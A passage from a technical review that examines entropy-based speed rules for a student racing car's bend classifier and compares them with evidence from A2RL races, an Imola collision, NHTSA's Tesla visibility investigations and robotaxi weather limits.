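The RS-NN classified 14 more images correctly than the CNN. Whether that lead could be luck depends on how many images only one of the two networks classified correctly. If the RS-NN alone was right on 24 and the CNN alone on 10, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but with counts of 40 and 26 the lead would fall short of the usual 5% significance level. Manchingal and colleagues do not publish these counts. The margins of error they do give, about 0.2 points, are smaller than the 0.54 points that a single test image is worth. The RS-NN's lead over the LB-BNN is 35 images, which is much less likely to be luck. Merging the classes closes most of that gap, so the LB-BNN's main difficulty was judging how sharp a bend was.

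All the seven-class scores probably overstate how well the networks read bends, for two reasons. "Straight" is the most common class and the one the RS-NN recognises most reliably. If 40% of the test images were straights and the network got 95% of those right, its accuracy on bends would be only about 62%. Successive frames, recorded at five a second, also look alike, and the paper does not mention keeping whole drives out of the training set, so some test images may be nearly identical to training images.

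Manchingal and colleagues describe the RS-NN as better calibrated, but they support this with entropy plots and do not compare confidence with accuracy. On the 268 ambiguous images, the RS-NN's entropies shifted clearly towards higher values, while the LB-BNN's peaked near 1.3 bits and the CNN's were lower on average. The plots help explain why the team chose the RS-NN for the car, but they do not give the share of ambiguous or ordinary images above any entropy threshold.

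### When the car slows down

The controller scales the planner's speed request at each time step according to the entropy. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 2ᴴ classes has an entropy of H bits, so the table also gives each threshold as a number of classes. The last column shows how far the requested speed can exceed the maximum safe speed for the bend before the reduced speed exceeds it too.

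| Entropy | Speed request | Equal to an even spread over | Excess speed it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | fewer than 4.6 classes | none |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 4.6 to 4.9 | 11% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 4.9 to 5.3 | 25% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 5.3 to 6.1 | 67% |
| 2.6 or more | throttle cut | more than 6.1 | any, given enough distance |

These thresholds confirm that the paper's entropies are in bits. Measured in nats, the entropy over seven classes could not reach even the lowest threshold, so the car would never have slowed.

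The thresholds are very high. The car keeps full speed until the network's prediction is as vague as an even spread over four or five of the seven possible answers. Some simple cases show what this allows:

- Half on "left-easy" and half on "left-hard" gives 1 bit, and the car keeps full speed.
- An even spread over four classes gives 2 bits and still full speed.
- An even spread over five classes gives 2.32 bits, and the car drops to 80%.
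- An even spread over six gives 2.58 bits and 60%. Only something close to an even spread over all seven cuts the throttle.

If the network gives any one class a probability of 0.54 or more, entropy cannot reach 2.2 and the car never slows. A probability of 0.36 for one class is enough to prevent a throttle cut.

The speed rule can slow the car less when the RS-NN gets the direction of a turn wrong than when it only misjudges how sharp the turn is. In the published averages, misreading a hard right-hander as a medium right-hander gave an entropy of 2.45 bits, which slows the car to 60%. Misreading it as an easy left-hander gave 2.31 bits, which slows the car only to 80%. These averages may rest on very few images, but the rule allows this outcome because entropy doesn't depend on which classes share the probability.

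The RS-NN's support for sets of classes could correct this if the controller chose its speed for the sharpest bend in the set, as with the conformal sets of Scarbro and colleagues. Instead, the rule reduces that support to one number. It also ignores the label. If the classifier reports a hard left with low entropy while the planner has drawn a nearly straight path, the car keeps its speed even though the two differ by about 60 degrees. Comparing the label with the planned path would catch that case and take almost no computing time.

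### Two drives

Manchingal and colleagues published one trace from a drive on an ordinary course and one from a course with random and fallen cones. Each trace shows the wheel speed the planner requested, the scaled request, and the points where entropy passed 2.6.

On the ordinary course, entropy stayed low for the first 35 seconds and the two lines nearly coincided. Between 35 and 50 seconds, in more complex turns, isolated marks and slight dips appeared. From 50 to 80 seconds, in tighter or more ambiguous sections, the marks clustered, with larger dips and a few near-stops. The published rule would cut the request to zero at every mark, so the controller probably smooths its commands in a way the paper does not describe.

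The researchers conclude that the car slowed only where the network was least confident, but this is true by construction because entropy sets the speed. The course was a regular one, of a kind familiar to the network, and nearly stopping there loses a lot of time in a race. A stretch that takes 10 seconds at the requested speed takes 16.7 seconds at 60% of that speed, which adds about 8% to an 80-second lap. The slowing was worthwhile if the network had misread those bends and the requested speed was too high for them, but the trace does not include the correct labels needed to check whether it had misread them.

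On the course with random and fallen cones, entropy often exceeded 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds. The scaled request stayed well below the planner's for much of the run and often fell close to zero. Driving very slowly through a random scatter of cones is sensible, since no correct path exists. But fallen cones are more common in racing than random scatters, and if each one raises entropy above 2.6, a car that knocks one over will slow down for it on every remaining lap.

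The throttle cut can also leave the car stuck. If the car stops in front of a confusing layout, its camera image barely changes, so entropy stays above 2.6 and the throttle request stays at zero. The near-stops in the traces ended, perhaps because the car rolled far enough for the image to change. Rolling might not help with a drop on the lens, which would move with the car. A rule for races needs a way to get the car moving again, such as driving at walking pace or switching to lidar.

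The car's stopping distance is also unclear. Manchingal and colleagues call the last step a "full stop" but describe it as a throttle cut and do not mention the brakes. From 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 6 m, while one that coasts and decelerates at 1 m/s² needs about 35 m.

### What the traces leave out

Both traces show only the commands sent to the car. The paper does not report how many cones were hit or how often track limits were broken with the rule on and off, so it is unclear whether the rule prevented any departures from the track. It also gives no lap times. The team used only the RS-NN to control speed, so the drives do not show whether its higher accuracy made a difference on the track. With the same thresholds, the LB-BNN's peak at 1.3 bits would have led to full speed almost everywhere, so a fair comparison would need separate thresholds for each network.

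A comparison with simpler monitors is also missing. Any rule that slows the car makes bends easier, so if the entropy rule adds 8% to the lap time, it should be compared with a car slowed evenly over the whole lap to add the same 8%. It should also be compared with a monitor that counts the detected cones on each side of the track and slows the car when one side has too few. On a course with fallen cones, that monitor might raise nearly the same alarms without a second network.

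A student team could run such a comparison if the disturbance is severe enough to cause frequent failures. If a safeguard cuts failures from 50% of runs to 20%, about 40 runs with it and 40 without give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. When only one lap in ten fails, the comparison takes 430 laps with the safeguard and 430 without.

### Rain and dusk

In their conclusion, Manchingal and colleagues list "poor visibility" among the situations in which the mechanism made the car cautious. Neither drive tested poor visibility, since the disturbance was always the position of the cones, and the 268 ambiguous images have no category for it.

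No published track test appears to have used an uncertainty-based rule to control a racing car's speed in rain or at dusk. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applies random-set and Bayesian networks to stored images of weather and cones in a chapter on autonomous racing. It argues that a car that recognises the weather can adapt its perception and planning, but its experiments are classification tests. The closest track evidence is the 30-minute wet run by Berrueta and colleagues, whose trigger was a forecast of the car's path rather than uncertainty in its images.

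Tests with misplaced cones are a poor guide to how the bend classifier will behave with a wet lens. Misplaced cones make the layout itself ambiguous, so several bend classes may look equally likely. But a water drop that hides the outer cones of a hard left may leave a clear picture of an easy left, in which case entropy would stay low and the car would continue at full speed. The RS-NN's entropy rose on an unfamiliar collection of images in the weather image tests, but those tests used a different classifier with different labels. They give no reason to expect a threshold of 2.2 bits to suit the bend classifier in the rain.

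The team found a way to get more from scarce labels, which could help with wet-weather images. It trained the networks in rounds, each time adding the images with the highest entropy. When it added five images per class in each round, the RS-NN reached about 75% accuracy with 140 labelled images, roughly the same as after training on the whole set, and was 5 to 10 points ahead of the CNN. When the team began with a random tenth of the data, mostly straights, the RS-NN outperformed the CNN only after 45% of the images had labels. Adding equal numbers per class also requires knowing each image's class before choosing it, which the researchers accept is less practical outside an experiment.

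This method selects images for labelling when the network's predictions are uncertain, so it misses wet bends that the network gets wrong with low entropy. A team would also need to label a random sample of wet frames.

Fursa and colleagues sprayed water on the lens while people drove. For a first track test in bad weather, a team could do the same on a dry track with the classifier controlling the speed. The tyres would keep their full grip, so any departure from the track would come from perception. The team could run the same bends with the rule on, with it off, and at a constant lower speed.

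## Evidence from races and road fleets

Unlike track tests, where the team chooses the disturbance, races and public roads expose cars to unplanned faults and weather, sometimes with serious consequences. But the published accounts rarely include the cars' logs.

### A dry day and a wet day in South Korea

Hyundai's 2014 Future Automobile Technology Competition in South Korea used a course with street signs, lane markings, pedestrians and a parking manoeuvre, so it was closer to a town than to a racing circuit. Radecki, Campbell and Matzen (2016) report in *All Weather Perception* that rain fell on the morning of the second day, and that two cars that had completed the course on the first day then crashed. They attribute the crashes mainly to perception failures caused by a wet road and humid air.

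Press reports broadly support this explanation but describe a messier event. Jalopnik's *This Is How Bad Self-Driving Cars Suck In The Rain* follows a car entered by the South Korean university KAIST. On the wet day, its team pressed the emergency stop at least twice. The car veered to the side of the road, narrowly missed a light pole and hit a barrier while parking. But it had also hit barricades on the dry first day, so that day was not a clean success for the car, if it was one of the two that Radecki and colleagues meant.

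Jalopnik blames the cameras and lidar more than the slippery surface, and also mentions the direction of the sun. HuffPost UK's *Self Driving Cars In The Rain Turn Into Sliding Death Traps* reports that the teams said visibility was a bigger problem than control. This is plausible because reflections on wet tarmac can hide lane paint, and the water deflects lidar pulses away from the car. However, neither report includes sensor data, and low sun could have caused some of the same errors.

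The competition is also weak evidence about how much rain raises the risk of a crash. Only four of the 12 teams reached the final round, and teams that make a cut have often performed better than usual, so some would probably do worse the next time in any weather. If each of the four prototypes had a 50% chance of crashing on any run, wet or dry, at least two would crash on the second day 69% of the time.

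The only safeguard known to have stopped the KAIST car was a person pressing a button. Teams racing full-size cars now rely on several kinds of sensor and on software that responds when a sensor fails.

### How the A2RL winner drives without cameras

Hoffmann and colleagues won the first A2RL final, in April 2024, with software that used no cameras to detect rivals or work out the car's position. They write that a car travelling at over 200 km/h needs to detect objects about 100 m away, and that only a combination of camera, radar and lidar can achieve this. Yet their own system tracked rivals up to 200 m away with lidar and radar alone.

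Three lidar units supply about 200,000 points per scan. Filters cut this to about 4,000 by removing points outside the track and those caused by dust, reflections and sensor defects. Two methods then search the remaining points for cars separately, one by grouping nearby points and the other with a neural network that takes 19.8 ms. Using two methods protects the system against an error in one of them, but heavy rain would weaken the input to both. The filters may also behave differently in spray, which the team does not discuss. Four radars cover areas the lidar cannot see, such as the blind spot behind the rear wing. The car raced on slick tyres, which have no tread and are meant for a dry track.

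The car finds its position with a satellite receiver that can be accurate to a few centimetres. Several parts of the Abu Dhabi circuit have no satellite coverage, so the software also compares lidar and radar scans with a three-dimensional map of the track that the team made beforehand. Hoffmann and colleagues report that this method was about as accurate as the satellite positions.

An extended Kalman filter, a program that repeatedly predicts the car's motion and corrects the prediction with new measurements, combines the sources. It gives each source less weight when that source's uncertainty rises. For two independent measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same position, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the basic rule is

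x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the satellite position has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the lidar position 10 cm, the satellite position gets 96% of the weight. If the satellite's standard deviation rises to 1 m under a bridge, its weight drops to 1%, and the car relies on lidar without having to slow down or cross an alarm threshold.

This is a working example of uncertainty as a safeguard on a full-size racing car, but for position, not images. It also depends on the stated uncertainty being accurate. If the satellite position is 1 m wrong while its stated standard deviation is still 2 cm, the formula puts the combined estimate off by 96 cm, unless another check rejects the measurement. An overconfident cone detector would cause the same problem if a team combined its output with lidar in this way.

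Small errors remain when a source drops out or returns, and they can make the car appear to have moved sideways when it has not. The team therefore tuned its controller to follow the planned path more closely, leaving a larger margin for these false movements.

A Formula Student car could copy the weighting but not the whole design, which needs a map made before the race. On the first lap of an unknown circuit, the car's lidar has no map to compare its scans with.

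### Who can stop a car during a race

Teams in A2RL may not interact with their cars during official sessions. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their engineers could send commands only in testing, while the organisers' control room can send them at any time and the car must obey. The control room uses race flags, which the car's software translates into a speed limit, permission to overtake, a following distance, or an order to return to the pits. The planner discards any path that would break such a speed limit.

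The software therefore has to detect a failed sensor itself. Every module on the team's car reports one of four states (OK, warning, error or stale), and a watchdog program checks that the reports keep arriving. Depending on the module and the severity of the fault, the car makes one of the three kinds of emergency stop described earlier. These reports can reveal a dead sensor or a crashed program, but they would reveal a wet lens only if the camera module measured something that water on the lens affects.

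Hoffmann and colleagues count backup sensors among the main reasons they won. A safe stop protects the car but ends the run. With a second way of finding its position, the car could finish test runs despite faults. The 2024 race was dry, so it did not test whether these backups would work in rain.

### Rain and hail at Imola

A2RL held its first race outside Abu Dhabi at Imola, Italy, on 5 September 2026. According to a press release from A2RL (2026), the teams had nine days of testing, with rain and at one point hail. A newly fitted wet-weather kit allowed all five teams to run, and together they completed 38 laps.

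That is fewer than eight laps per team. The fastest lap of the later race took 1 minute 40 seconds, so 38 laps at that pace would take just over an hour. The release gives no speeds or incidents for the wet running and no information on whether any car used its cameras. Even if all 38 laps were wet and crash-free, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about 8% per lap, assuming independent laps.

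Full-size driverless cars can run on a wet circuit, as Berrueta and colleagues' car did for 30 minutes at up to 20 m/s. However, a student car has no map on its first lap, so it depends much more on its camera.

### A safety stop with another car close behind

Five cars entered the 12-lap Imola race, but the car from TUM, the Munich university team that had won in 2024 and 2025, retired with a brake problem after the formation lap. The Unimore car was leading, with PoliMOVE less than a second behind, when it slowed abruptly and PoliMOVE hit it from behind. The collision put both cars out, and Kinetiz won the race.

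A2RL says only that Unimore had a technical issue. Motorsport.com's *A2RL's first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* (2026) reports that a sensor failure "essentially blinded" the car and triggered safety protocols that stopped it quickly, and that PoliMOVE was too close to swerve. The article is promotional in tone and does not identify the sensor. Neither account gives weather as a cause or mentions an alarm based on uncertainty.

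If the Motorsport.com account is right, the fallback worked as designed and still caused a collision. A car on an empty track can brake as hard as possible when its sensors fail. If a rival is close behind, the safety of the stop also depends on how quickly that rival reacts and how hard it can brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at speed v, and the second is τ seconds behind. The leader brakes at a rate a₁ and the follower, after a reaction time t, at a rate a₂. If the follower brakes no harder than the leader, it avoids a collision when

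t ≤ τ − (v/2)(1/a₂ − 1/a₁)

When two cars travel 0.8 s apart at 50 m/s (180 km/h) and both brake at 20 m/s², they will not touch if the follower reacts within 0.8 s. If the follower can brake at only 15 m/s², perhaps because it has lost downforce in the leader's disturbed air, it must react within 0.38 s. These figures are illustrative because neither account gives the speeds or braking rates at the moment of the crash.

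The follower's software may also predict that the leader will keep going. Hoffmann and colleagues' program compares a rival's speed with the speed of a typical racing line and holds that ratio constant. If a leader on a straight has braked from 50 to 40 m/s, the program predicts that it will continue at about 40 m/s and travel 80 m in the next two seconds. A car braking at 20 m/s² would stop in the same time, after 40 m. The program corrects its prediction with every new scan, but each correction uses up part of the reaction time.

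The same team had a similar crash in 2024, when its car hit a rival that braked for a corner earlier than predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a single predicted path cannot cover everything a rival might do. Their software also normally ignores a car behind unless it is close and far enough to one side to be attempting to overtake. This is a reasonable division of responsibility in normal racing, but the leader would then brake without accounting for a car directly behind it.

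Braking more gently would give the car behind more time, but a car without sensors would travel further blind. From 50 m/s, a stop at 20 m/s² takes 2.5 s and 62.5 m, while a stop at 5 m/s² takes 10 s and 250 m. With the accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² used earlier, the car's position estimate would be off by about 0.3 m after the hard stop and 5 m after the gentle one. A working satellite receiver or a second lidar would reduce that error, so backup sensors also allow a gentler stop.

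Traffic also changes the best alarm threshold. In the earlier example, where slowing lost half a second, it was worthwhile if the chance of leaving the track was above 0.5%. If slowing sharply also brings a 5% chance of a collision that loses 100 seconds, the expected loss rises to 5.5 seconds, and slowing is worthwhile only if the chance of leaving the track is above 5.5%. A rule like the Oxford Brookes car's, which cuts the throttle when entropy is high, would need different settings with a rival close behind. The student car runs alone, so its tests do not cover this risk.

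### Needless braking on public roads

Road cars have also braked unnecessarily. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in 2022 into unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

This is compatible with the evidence from Imola. Drivers on public roads usually leave longer gaps than racing cars do, and a Tesla driver can press the accelerator when the car slows for no reason. Brief slowing is also less dangerous than a full emergency stop. The NHTSA decision suggests a mild fallback can be tolerable in traffic even when it is sometimes unnecessary.

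### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

On the same day, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in another investigation, into cars that failed to recognise when camera visibility was poor. The system involved is Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person remains responsible. It relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect degraded camera performance. This software is a runtime monitor whose main fallback is to alert the driver.

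NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By 18 March 2026, the date of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, the count had reached nine, and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Just Auto reports that NHTSA was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

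In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before impact. In the additional crashes that Tesla's responses revealed, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor therefore seems to have failed along with the perception system it was supposed to check, as uncertainty-based monitors can when a network is confidently wrong. NHTSA has not published enough about the software to show whether it used the network's own uncertainty.

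Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a way of reading camera data, "direct photon counting", that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had this change or when they had received it.

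The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way as of October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The analysis is the last stage before NHTSA decides whether to close the case or seek a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a report by the news site Electrek. The same article says that Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and that the investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

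### How long a warning takes

The NHTSA letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is useful to a racing team because it breaks down the delay in a safeguard. NHTSA asks Tesla for the time between:

- the moment an obscurity comes into view and the moment the system recognises it
- that recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the first detection and any alert to the driver
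- the alert and the system's disengagement.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks how the system recognises poor visibility, for example through confidence scores or sensor monitoring, and which conditions it cannot recognise. For each crash, the agency asks for the number and type of visibility alerts during the drive, and the time between the last alert and the impact.

A racing team could log the same intervals and add the delay before the brakes respond to get the reaction time for the sight-distance formula. In the earlier rain example, with 20 m of visible track and braking at 6 m/s², the safe speed was 14 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s. If recognition, decision and braking delay add up to 1.5 s, the safe speed drops to about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

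A human driver needs a much earlier warning. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a person who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 118 m to stop. Racing software would save most of the two seconds, but no person could take over if its other sensors were also impaired.

NHTSA also requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's answers could provide evidence on glare from a sun above the horizon, which none of the image tests isolated. They would be less useful for judging the effect of a wet lens, because the letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. Rain that a road car can wipe away may still block the view of a racing camera without a wiper.

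### Nine crashes over an unknown distance

Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove on FSD in glare, fog or dust. The rate would be one crash per 1.1 million miles if they covered 10 million miles in such conditions, and one per 111 million if they covered 1 billion. The letter includes a request for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather, so the answer will not be enough to calculate the rate either.

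The crash count is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. Drivers may also wrongly say a system was on. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. When Digital Trends reported the crash, investigators had not confirmed his account or established that poor visibility played a part.

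NHTSA's investigation collects crashes, so it mostly misses the cases where the monitor warned drivers in time and they took over. The findings show that the monitor can fail in glare, fog and dust, but not the share of perception failures it catches, which a racing team would need to know to choose a threshold. Race reports have the same bias. The collision at Imola became news, but spectators would not notice a car switching from a failed sensor to a working one and finishing the lap.

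### Keeping the cars parked

Driverless taxi operators can also limit the weather in which their cars run. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo and Cruise to offer commercial rides in September 2021, it approved driving in rain and light fog. Such a limit does not depend on the network detecting its own errors, since an operator can apply it, or weather station readings can trigger it, before the car sets off. It also avoids alarms that come too late for the car to stop.

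However, a fixed limit is only as reliable as the measure it uses. "Light fog" does not specify visibility in metres, and low sun can dazzle a camera even when the forecast is clear. Fog patches can also form after a car has left, so an operator still needs a fallback on the road.

Race organisers could apply the same principle by setting a minimum visibility for each speed. With a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s, a car at 20 m/s needs to see about 39 m of track. The organisers could lower the speed limit when visibility falls below that distance and stop the session when even a slow lap is unsafe. An operator whose cars never drive in thick fog will have no crashes in it, so its good safety record doesn't show how its cameras would perform there.
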